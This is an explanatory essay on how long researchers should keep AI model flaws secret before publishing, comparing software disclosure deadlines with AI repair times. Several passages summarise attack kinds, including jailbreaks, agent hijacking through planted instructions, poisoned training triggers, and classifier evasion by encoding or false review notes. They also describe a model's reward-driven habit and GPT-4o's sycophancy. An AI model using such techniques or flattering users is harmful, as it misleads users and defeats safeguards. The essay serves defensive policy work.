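# How long to keep an AI model flaw secret when fixing it means retraining

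## What an embargo is and where the ninety-day deadline came from

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it later. The practice developed for ordinary software. For example, a researcher who finds a bug that would let an attacker take over a web browser reports it to the company that makes the browser, then keeps quiet while the company prepares a patch. Security people call this period of silence an embargo. Many researchers set a limit on it, and the best-known limit is ninety days.

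Researchers who find flaws in AI models have adopted this practice. A flaw here is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that lets the model break a safety or security policy. One common kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The vendor is the company that develops or serves the model and can change it. The practice suits models less well than browsers, because a programmer can often fix a browser by editing a few lines of code, while a model's flaw may lie in numbers that only more training will change.

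### One disclosure from start to finish

On 27 June 2025 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious bugs in widely used software, told Dolby about one in its Unified Decoder. Device makers build this audio software into their products. *Reporting Transparency* (2025), Project Zero's public list of pending reports, gives the deadline as 25 September, ninety days later.

A report of this kind contains a detailed technical description and often code that reproduces the fault. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the bug is real and judges how severe it is. If nobody answers, the finder can warn the vendor and publish anyway, or ask a go-between for help, usually the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report and, if they accept the case, try to reach the vendor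 themselves.

Then engineers write a patch and test it, sometimes with the finder's help. Testing is worthwhile because a first patch can be incomplete or introduce another vulnerability, and Google Project Zero (2019) mentions several occasions when this happened. The vendor releases the patch, usually with a short public notice, and the finder publishes the technical details at the same time or some weeks later.

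Users still have to install the patch, which can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). A component like Dolby's adds another step, because the patch goes first to the device maker, who has to include it in an update before any customer receives it.

### Embargo, deadline and extension

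An embargo is meant to give developers time to have a fix ready before attackers hear of the bug, as Bressers (2026) explains in *Dear Open Source Developers*. Embargoes are hard to keep. Developers cannot put a secret fix in their public code repository, so they lose the automatic tests and outside reviewers that would normally catch mistakes. Somebody also has to track who knows what about each of several bugs at once. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgot one step in a very long procedure. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that a flood of bug reports has strained large open-source projects with a ninety-day maximum embargo and led to more accidental leaks.

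A deadline is the date on which the finder will publish, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. An extension is extra time the finder grants after making the report, usually on conditions such as a firm release date for the patch.

Two people can agree on "fourteen days" and mean different dates, because they start counting at different events. Project Zero counts from the day it notifies the vendor. CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to make contact, so a company gains no time by ignoring the message. Linux kernel developers, at least until they revised their guide in November 2026, counted their occasional embargoes from the moment a fix existed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns reporters that the private mailing list for Linux distributions counts from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. For a flaw that takes long to repair, the starting event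 can matter more than the number of days, because an embargo counted from the fix can't expire until the vendor has one.

Several things can end an embargo early. Someone else may publish the flaw. The vendor may ask for publication, perhaps to coincide with its own security bulletin. A developer may put the fix in a public repository. The people who run the Linux lists generally treat that as publication, since attackers read code changes too. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy protects far less, so CERT/CC may publish sooner and Google's limit drops to seven days.

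### Forty-five days, ninety days and fourteen days

CERT/CC's 45-day limit is the oldest customary disclosure period still in use. In an announcement dated 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told a security mailing list that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this rule and explains the reasons for it. Forty-five days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, and CERT/CC doubts that a shorter one would help. Waiting indefinitely for a patch is also a problem, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel that they have to go public alone, sometimes with a working attack, to force the vendor to act.

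CERT/CC also shortens the period when there is evidence of exploitation and lengthens it for what its policy calls "hard changes", meaning changes to a technical standard or to the core components of an operating system. Disclosure practice therefore allowed for slow repairs well before anyone had to think about retraining a language model.

Project Zero adopted its ninety-day deadline out of frustration with slow fixes. Before Google set up the team (in 2014, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*), its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero says many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team wanted a period that was ambitious but achievable, and ninety days was a judgement about what software companies could manage if pushed. Its account does not derive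 the number from a measurement of how long repairs take.

The team has changed the rule several times. In early 2015 it published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team then added a 14-day grace period for vendors who could name a release date within those two weeks. The old rule could be a problem for companies that ship patches once a month, since their next release might be due two days after the deadline. In 2021 the team added a 30-day wait after the patch, so that users could install it before the details came out. People often mean this "90+30" rule when they speak of the ninety-day custom.

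In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish on day 90 in nearly every case, whether or not the bug was fixed, and would no longer allow a grace period or an added month. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows when the details of two imaginary bugs would come out under successive versions of the policy. One is patched on day 47, an example from Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The other is patched on day 100 by a vendor that asked for the grace period where there was one.

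| Rule | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, with grace period | day 47 | day 100 |
| 2021, "90+30" | day 77 | day 120 |
| November 2026 | day 90 | day 90 |
| February 2027 | day 60 | day 60 |
| January 2028 | day 30 | day 30 |

Under the last of these, users of the first product would spend 17 days with a public flaw and no patch. Silvanovich accepts this because attackers with AI tools can now find the same bugs quickly. Others have drawn a similar conclusion. GNOME (2026), the project behind a widely used Linux desktop, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in August. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 or 45 days, starting in January 2027, for bugs the company finds in other people's software.

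In an earlier change, from July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publishing the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, aimed it at companies further down the supply chain. A phone maker that knows a chip supplier has received a report can start asking for the patch. Willis did not expect the notices to help attackers, because the team would withhold technical details, attack code and anything else likely to help someone find the bug until the deadline. But Willis conceded that vendors with no companies below them in the chain might get unwelcome attention for problems only they could solve. Silvanovich does not list these notices among the things the 2026 policy removes. With such notices, a finder can keep the details of a flaw secret while disclosing that it exists,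 an option that will matter for flaws that take a long time to repair.

The shortest of the periods applies to two private mailing lists where the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, share advance warning of bugs. In *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, Openwall sets a maximum of 14 days, prefers fewer than seven and calls one day a reasonable minimum. It asks reporters to consider going first to the developers of the affected software, so that a fix is ready or nearly ready when the distributions hear of the problem. The two weeks then cover packaging and testing, which is why the limit can be so much shorter than ninety days.

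Embargoes on these lists run close to the limit. According to Openwall's records for the lists, a flaw in OpenStack Nova, a program for running cloud servers, was reported on 5 February 2026 and made public on 17 February, 11.74 days later. A set of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, stayed under embargo for 14.15 days that spring. That exceeded the limit, the strictest of these periods, by a few hours because those involved chose to wait for patches that were about to appear in the main kernel source.

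### What a deadline is for

A deadline puts pressure on the vendor to act and ensures that users eventually learn of a risk they face.

The evidence for the pressure comes mostly from Project Zero's own records. By late July 2025, it had 2,131 reports marked new or fixed under the ninety-day rule, and it had published only 95 without a patch. Since the grace period began, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs within ninety days and another 238 in the two weeks after that. Project Zero also says that one vendor's response became 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose those two examples itself, and software firms were getting better at patching for other reasons in the same years. Still, the 238 fixes in the two weeks after the deadline are hard to explain unless vendors were watching the date.

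CERT/CC describes its policy as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. Users who know about a flaw can sometimes protect themselves by switching off a feature, restricting who can reach a server, or watching the logs for signs of attack. But publishing without a patch also informs attackers. Project Zero has answered that its typical report covers only one of the several bugs an attacker must chain together, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. The team also observes that attackers prefer published bugs that take little extra work. Project Zero's reassurance applies poorly to AI models, because a jailbreak may take no extra work beyond copying the text.

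When a vendor is already working as fast as it can, more pressure won't speed up the fix, and the case for publishing depends on what users could do with the news. Silvanovich reports that some of the vendors Project Zero consulted in 2026 worried that pressure could even backfire, because companies unable to meet a deadline would accept failure and stop trying. Project Zero has made exceptions for such cases, but by mid-2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 cases out of 2,103. The longest of these embargoes lasted 216 days and covered Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors already used in a great many of the world's computers.

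### Where a repair can go in an AI system

What users call "the model" has several parts, and a vendor can make a repair in any of them. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds to text. Changing them takes further training, either fine-tuning on a comparatively small set of examples or a longer run. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens the model's input or output and blocks some of it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor or an application's developer places before the user's text. Ordinary software handles accounts, keeps logs and carries out actions, such as opening a web page or running code, in response to the model's output. Engineers can patch that software much as they would patch a browser. When the vendor runs the system on its own machines,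 users get a change to any of these parts without installing anything, so the 30 days that Project Zero once added for installation would be largely unnecessary. With open weights, which anyone can download, the vendor cannot change the copies people already have.

When a vendor runs the system in-house, outsiders also cannot easily see whether a flaw has been repaired. Silvanovich writes that deciding whether a bug counts as fixed has always been awkward, particularly for code that the vendor neither ships to users nor makes public. Project Zero often had to go back and forth with a vendor several times over a single report. Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model faces this problem from the start. They can retry the attack and see it fail without knowing whether the weights have changed or a classifier has learned to recognise that one attack.

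Repair times also vary widely, from days for some new classifiers to the wait for another training run. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, remarked in passing that the Linux lists' 14 days is far shorter than the training period of a large model. Dahlman was discussing whether secrets typed into a chatbot could leak through its training, and in the same discussion Stanley passed on an estimate from colleagues that new data takes around six months to reach a public model. Neither was timing a repair, and a vendor can fine-tune a model much faster than it can build a new one. But six months is twice the customary ninety days and six times the limit Project Zero plans for 2028, so a repair that has to wait for a new model could miss the deadline.

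## What counts as a fix, and how long each kind takes

An interim mitigation blocks the known uses of a flaw but leaves the flaw in place, while a full fix removes it. In one harmless case, OpenAI staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, and noticed that the model kept putting goblins into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward in earlier training that scored answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. As an interim mitigation, the company added a line against goblins to the model's standing instructions. It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who prefer the original behavior. The full fix was to drop the reward and filter the training data, which could only help models trained afterwards.

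The same repair can be either kind, depending on where the flaw is. If a vendor's classifier misses dangerous requests written in Morse code, training the classifier to recognise them repairs the part that was broken. But if a model has memorised someone's phone number, a classifier that blocks the number in the model's output leaves it in the weights, and a user may still get the number by having the model disguise it.

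### Prompts, filters and ordinary code

The quickest fixes require no retraining. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

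Willison (2025), a programmer, published a comparison of the two prompts, which shows that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Deleting such a line undoes only the behavior it caused. OpenAI attributed much of the trouble to changes in training, so it also needed the rollback. A rollback is quick because the older version already exists and has been in service, but it fixes only flaws introduced by the latest update. A jailbreak that also worked on the previous version would still work after the rollback.

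A filter is about as quick to change. The simplest kind blocks any message that matches a pattern of characters. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested such filters in *Rapid Response*, using a language model to write the patterns from examples of an attack. One example of each attack was enough to cut its success rate more than fifteenfold. The patterns did noticeably worse against variants, as one might expect of a method that matches text. Before releasing a filter, the vendor has to test it on a large sample of ordinary messages, because a pattern that blocks a coded request for something dangerous may also block a student's homework on ciphers.

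Ordinary code can be quick to fix as well. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed them within one business day.

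These were partly traditional software flaws. CAISI at first thought other protections would stop anyone from exploiting them. Its staff then combined them with agent hijacking, in which text the agent reads contains instructions its user never gave. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't say which part it repaired, but fixing one part would have stopped the attack, and fixing a software bug takes no training. The one-day repair is therefore weak evidence about how fast a vendor can make a model resistant to hijacking. Another flaw in the same product took longer to fix. Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported it on 4 August 2025, and its press release says OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks.

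### Updating a safety classifier

To update a classifier, a vendor collects examples of the attack, generates many more like them, adds harmless messages and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. Peng and colleagues tested this method with just one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a language model to write up to a thousand imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and fine-tuned a classifier on the results. Averaged over three models, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6 percent for those six kinds and by 93.6 percent for variants the classifier had not seen.

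The attack success rate across both test sets fell from 12 percent without the imitations to about 1.3 percent with the full thousand. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. But Peng and colleagues measured speed by the number of examples the defender needed and gave no time in hours.

Sangfor, a Chinese company, takes 16 hours to update the small classifier that screens conversations for its business customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which the company has used since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming that a new kind of harmful request is getting through and preparing the evidence, including at least 30 examples. AI agents then take five hours to write some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and three more to check them and discard many that the current classifier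 already handles easily. Training takes six hours, and a second stage, when needed, brings the total to 24. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job.

Before release, a new version of the classifier must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat. The F1 score falls both when a classifier misses harmful messages and when it flags harmless ones. The score on any earlier threat may not drop by more than five points, because training on one attack can make a classifier worse at detecting another.

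Sangfor's updated classifier caught more attacks and wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests. The original had flagged 67 percent of harmless role-play requests, apparently because it had come to treat role-play itself as suspicious. The update cut that to below 2 percent. For gambling-related requests, the share of harmful messages caught rose from 43 to 99 percent, while false alarms fell from 18 to 1.5 percent. Ming and colleagues credit harmless training examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how to discourage gambling.

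Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little written material to train on. The agents that write the examples are weak in such languages, and after two failed rounds Sangfor's staff took over. The classifier also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so these results don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. The 16 hours exclude the time taken to notice a threat and the final release review.

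Larger vendors have reported less about timing. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led to ordinary engineering changes and others to extra training for the classifiers. The frequent meetings suggest that repairs moved quickly, but OpenAI does not say how long any one repair took.

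Sometimes the vendor decides that another round of training isn't enough. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that government testers found. One was that content could get past the classifier if a false note said a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that. The other was a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, which hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. To fix that, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

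Anthropic has also published how often its classifiers cause refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers trained with an improved method, after the paper's earlier experiments, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percent on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Even that rate would mean 50,000 refusals in a hundred million requests.

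Those figures can get much worse when a vendor is cautious. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. Narrowing it took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The new version caused about 85 percent fewer interruptions for biology questions. A vendor in a hurry can release a crude classifier first and refine it later, but users have to put up with false alarms in the meantime.

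### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The best-documented case of a vendor repairing a jailbreak under pressure also involves Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to stop the public from using that model for cyberattacks.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that on the Thursday evening Amazon told US officials its researchers had got past those safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was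 unavailable by about 10 p.m.

People still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" when it first heard about the flaw.

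Anthropic then trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable back the next day.

Those 18 days covered more than training a classifier. Anthropic and the government also reviewed the evidence, negotiated and ran tests, and on 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work of those weeks as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so the 18 days are best read as a rough upper limit on the technical work. They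 are also one example of how long a repair can take when a government has to approve it.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique. Peng and colleagues also tested variants, which are closer to what an attacker would try after reading a published report, but Anthropic gives no figure for variants. The repair also left the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities intact. Anthropic wants Mythos customers to have that skill, and training it out of the shared model would have taken it away from them too. In a case like this, the safeguards are what needs repair, and a good enough classifier could count as a full fix.

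The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did, and the system sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. It had already set Fable's classifiers to block a wide range of probably harmless requests, so that a small mistake would be less likely to let a dangerous one through.

The times in the table start and stop at different events, so they don't rank the repairs by speed.

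| Repair | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, system prompt | From recognising the problem to changing the prompt | Same day |
| GPT-4o, rollback | Restoring the previous version | About 24 hours |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI's findings | From report to repair | One business day |
| ChatGPT Agent, Aurascape's finding | From report to repair | Within two weeks |
| Sangfor's classifier | From confirming a threat to a version that passes its tests | 16 to 24 hours |
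| Fable 5, cybersecurity classifier | From export controls to their removal | 18 days |
| Fable 5, biology classifier | From rewriting the rules to checking the result | "Several weeks" |

For a finder setting an embargo on a jailbreak, the most useful figure is the time from an outside report to a working new classifier. The Fable repair is the closest example, though a government was involved.

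### Fine-tuning and unlearning

To repair a jailbreak by fine-tuning the main model, the vendor trains it on examples of the attack paired with the response it should have given. This can be a more thorough fix than a classifier, because the model itself becomes less likely to comply. But fine-tuning reduces the chance of a bad response without eliminating it, and only on inputs that resemble the examples. A model trained too hard on refusals will also refuse reasonable requests.

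A retrained model needs more testing because the same weights do everything the product does. OpenAI says it tests each newly trained version of a ChatGPT model automatically on mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and runs safety tests that can block a release. Experts spend time talking to the model, and then a small group of users tries it. Outside testers also try to break more powerful models. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed all the checks that applied to it. Some of the experts had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model.

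None of the vendors' accounts above gives a time for fine-tuning a main model to repair a security flaw. Sangfor's six hours of training were for a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, much smaller than the models it protects. But training probably takes less time than the testing that follows.

Retraining can make a model less accurate without fully fixing the flaw. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) gives an example from older work on image recognition, the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle tampering. The extra training used over a billion images and cut accuracy from 79 to 62 percent, and the tampering still worked more than half the time. Language models are a different technology, but the example is a reason not to assume that a flaw is fixed just because the retraining was extensive.

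Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific material from a model, such as a private document or instructions for making a weapon. Under the strict standard, it succeeds if the model behaves as if the vendor had never trained it on that material. Training a new model without the material meets this standard by definition. Methods that need less computation approximate it, typically by training the model to do worse on the unwanted text and as well as before on everything else.

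Approximate unlearning is hard to check. A model may stop repeating a document when asked directly but still repeat it when the request is reworded, or after a little more training on something else. If testers can't extract the document, it may be gone, or they may not have tried the right method. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so that a model made to forget how to grow a dangerous virus gives worse answers about vaccines. The training may take no longer than other fine-tuning, but checking that it worked is likely to take up more of an embargo than the training.

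### A new training run

A large new training run produces new weights and lets the vendor leave out bad data or change what the training rewards. It is the slowest and most expensive repair. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its largest model at the time, and could have corrected the data and retrained, but decided that fixing the bug was not worth the estimated $4.6 million. Vendors make the same calculation about security flaws, so a finder who waits for a full fix may be waiting for retraining that the vendor has already decided against.

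Even a willing vendor can be too late to fix a flaw in its next model. OpenAI's staff first clearly saw the goblin habit in GPT-5.1, in November 2025, but did not connect it to the reward until GPT-5.4, several months later. By then they knew the remedy, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. The same could happen with a security flaw that a researcher reports, or a vendor diagnoses, shortly after a training run has started. The vendor would have to correct the unfinished model by other means or leave the full fix to the following model.

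A new training run needs at least as much testing as fine-tuning, and it can introduce flaws that the old model did not have. It could also lead to more or fewer wrongly blocked requests, because the vendor usually changes much else at the same time.

### Flaws that need new weights

Memorised data is the clearest case. Models sometimes store passages of their training text and can repeat them, as researchers showed with ChatGPT. A filter can block a known passage, but the passage stays in the weights until the vendor removes it through unlearning or trains a model without it.

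An attacker can poison training data by planting text where a vendor is likely to collect it, such as on public web pages, so that the finished model has a hidden trigger. The model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the input, then does what the attacker wanted. If the finder reports the phrase, the vendor can block it the same day. But the attacker may have planted other phrases, and ordinary fine-tuning may not remove those triggers because its examples don't contain them. A full fix means finding the planted text, removing it and retraining from a point before the model saw it. Even then, testers can check only the triggers they know about.

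Some flaws are general weaknesses in what the model learned. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why jailbreaks are among them. Nobody writes down the line between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse. Training estimates that line from examples, and the estimate will be wrong in places. Better data makes the estimate more accurate but not exact.

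So even a new training run will not remove jailbreaks as a class. Anthropic suspects that no vendor can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. An embargo that lasted until a model was immune to jailbreaks would never end, so a finder has to ask for a narrower fix, such as one that stops the reported technique and its close variants.

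### Are jailbreaks slow to fix?

Google and two of its critics disagree about how long that narrower repair takes. Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for flaws in AI products and asks people to report them through the products' feedback buttons instead, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The buttons record the context and model version that Google's teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training", according to the company's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*.

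Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such repairs don't have to be slow, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to vendors, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for vendors.

The experiments mostly support them. Peng and colleagues got most of the improvement from one example per attack, while Sangfor needs at least 30. Ming and colleagues also tested Sangfor's updated classifier on attacks they had reproduced from other researchers' papers and kept out of its training, and it scored between 92 and 97. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which also learns from new attacks as they arrive, reached its best performance after 2 to 38 small updates, with a median of 2.

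AdaptiveGuard learns only from messages that its detector marks as unusual, so it can't learn from attacks that the detector misses. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, the detector flagged none of the messages, so the classifier didn't learn from them. Coordinated disclosure fills this gap because a researcher who reports a jailbreak has already identified the attack.

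Peng and colleagues say rapid repair suits attacks where each success does little damage, since the vendor can learn from the first few, but may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the repair works may design around it. A private report eases the concern about a single harmful answer if the vendor hears of the technique before anyone has misused it. It does not stop attackers from designing around the repair, and publication would make that problem worse.

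Google and its critics are partly talking about different repairs. Google is right that a deeper repair needs safety training across the whole model, which takes time. But a vendor can often block a reported technique much sooner with a classifier, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. The evidence for this is good enough to undercut the argument that vendors can refuse detailed reports because training is slow, since a rapid repair starts from the examples in such a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found a way to complain about a particular response, but none to describe a jailbreak's method.

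### Open weights

None of these repairs is complete once a vendor has released a model's weights. The vendor can train a corrected version, but anyone who kept the old file can keep running it, and an attacker would want to. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that the GPT-4o rollback would have been impossible with an open model.

A classifier doesn't solve the problem either, because people who run the model on their own machines can leave the classifier out. If the vendor fine-tunes a new version to refuse dangerous requests, users can undo that with more fine-tuning. Unlearning would do more if it really removed the material, but it too would protect only the new version.

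Many people also adapt open models, so the same flaw ends up in many slightly different versions. Lohn and Hoffman observed that these differences make it hard to tell who is vulnerable, to write one patch for everybody and to check that it worked. They compared such systems to old software that its maker no longer supports. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service still relied on Windows XP machines for which no patch was available.

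The vendor of an open-weight model cannot fix every copy, so a finder who waits for that will never disclose the flaw. Other organisations can still partially protect users. Companies that offer the model as an online service can install the corrected version or put a classifier in front of it. Organisations that run their own copies can restrict what the model is connected to, if somebody tells them there is a reason to. Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure should be aimed more at users than it is for ordinary software, since users are the ones who can still act.

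## What a longer embargo gains and what it costs

Publishing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it both warns users and helps attackers. An embargo delays both effects, but only until someone else finds the flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. The best embargo length therefore depends on how soon rediscovery is likely and how much users could do to protect themselves if warned.

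### An illustration with invented numbers

A short calculation shows how these things combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0. Other people rediscover it at a rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), so the chance that somebody has done so by day t is 1 − e^(−λt), which starts at zero and approaches one. From then on the flaw causes h units of harm a day. The expected daily harm during the embargo is therefore

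h(1 − e^(−λt))

After publication many more attackers know the flaw, and they would cause H units of harm a day if users did nothing. Users who have read the warning avoid a share a of that harm, for example by switching off a feature. The daily harm after publication is

H(1 − a)

Keeping the secret for another day is worthwhile as long as the embargo harm is smaller than the harm after publication. The best date to publish is the day the embargo harm becomes the larger of the two, or the day of the fix if that comes sooner.

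If h = 2, H = 10 and the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 50 percent, then λ is about 0.0077. If users can avoid 90 percent of the harm (a = 0.9), publication leads to 1 unit of harm a day. The embargo harm reaches 1 unit a day on day 90, when the chance of rediscovery is one half, so day 90 is the best date to publish. If users can avoid only half of the harm (a = 0.5), publication leads to 5 units a day. The embargo harm can never exceed 2 units a day, so the finder should wait for the fix, however long it takes.

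The table adds up the harm from the report to a fix on day 180.

| Publication date | Total harm, a = 0.9 | Total harm, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 180 | 900 |
| Day 90 | 140 | 500 |
| Day 180, with the fix | 165 | 165 |

A finder who doesn't know how much users can do should lean towards waiting. Wrongly waiting for the fix adds 25 units of harm, while wrongly publishing on day 90 adds 335. With these numbers, the finder would have to be about 93 percent sure that a is 0.9 rather than 0.5 before publishing on day 90.

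The date is also very sensitive to a. It is day 37 when a is 0.95 and day 180 when a is 0.85. At 0.8 or below, publishing before the fix is never best, because a has to be larger than 1 − h/H. Finders can use the formula to see what the date depends on, but not to pick a date, because nobody can estimate the effect of a warning to within five percentage points.

The comparison does not include the time needed for the repair. If users can avoid 90 percent of the harm, day 90 is the best date to disclose the flaw whether the fix takes six months or two years. A slow repair justifies a long embargo only when users can do little to protect themselves before it is ready.

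How much users can do to protect themselves from a flaw in an AI model varies a great deal. If a flaw lets a web page hijack an AI agent, users can disconnect the agent from their email, so *a* may be high. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the people at risk may never have used the model, and a warning does almost nothing for them. If a model has memorised someone's phone number, that person can change the number, but a private message would be enough to prompt them to do so.

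If an attacker planted a trigger in the training data, the attacker knew about it before the finder did, so the embargo harm is h from the first day. With h = 2 and a = 0.9, the finder should warn users at once. The finder can tell them that the model has a hidden trigger without publishing the phrase, which other attackers could use.

### Adding a filter

A vendor may block most attacks with a filter while working on a full fix. If the filter lets through the same share of attacks before and after publication, it reduces both kinds of harm by the same proportion, so the best publication date doesn't change. But choosing the wrong date does much less harm. If day 90 is better, waiting until day 180 adds 25 units of harm without a filter, and 2.5 with one that lets through one attack in ten from day 0.

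Publication may also help attackers get past the filter, since they can study the technique and look for versions the filter doesn't recognise. If the share getting through rises from 10 percent to 15 percent after publication, the best date in the a = 0.9 case moves from day 90 to day 180. If it rises to 20 percent, the finder should wait for the full fix.

A rise of that size is plausible. After the retraining that Peng and colleagues tested, known attacks succeeded at 0.4 percent of the original rate and unfamiliar variants at 6.4 percent, sixteen times as much. Publication probably has a smaller effect than that, because people who rediscover a flaw during the embargo will often have found a variant as well. Publication also brings in other researchers, who may find holes in the filter and report them. Still, a filter gives the finder a reason to withhold the technical details for longer,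 provided the vendor is using the time to replace the filter with something better.

### What a deadline does to the vendor's speed

So far the date of the fix has been a given. A deadline is useful largely because it can bring that date forward.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treat the embargo as a way for a body like CERT/CC to influence the vendor. In their model, a planner acting for society chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm to users, so it tends to release the patch later than is best for society. The planner responds by shortening the embargo. A longer embargo also does not always produce a better patch.

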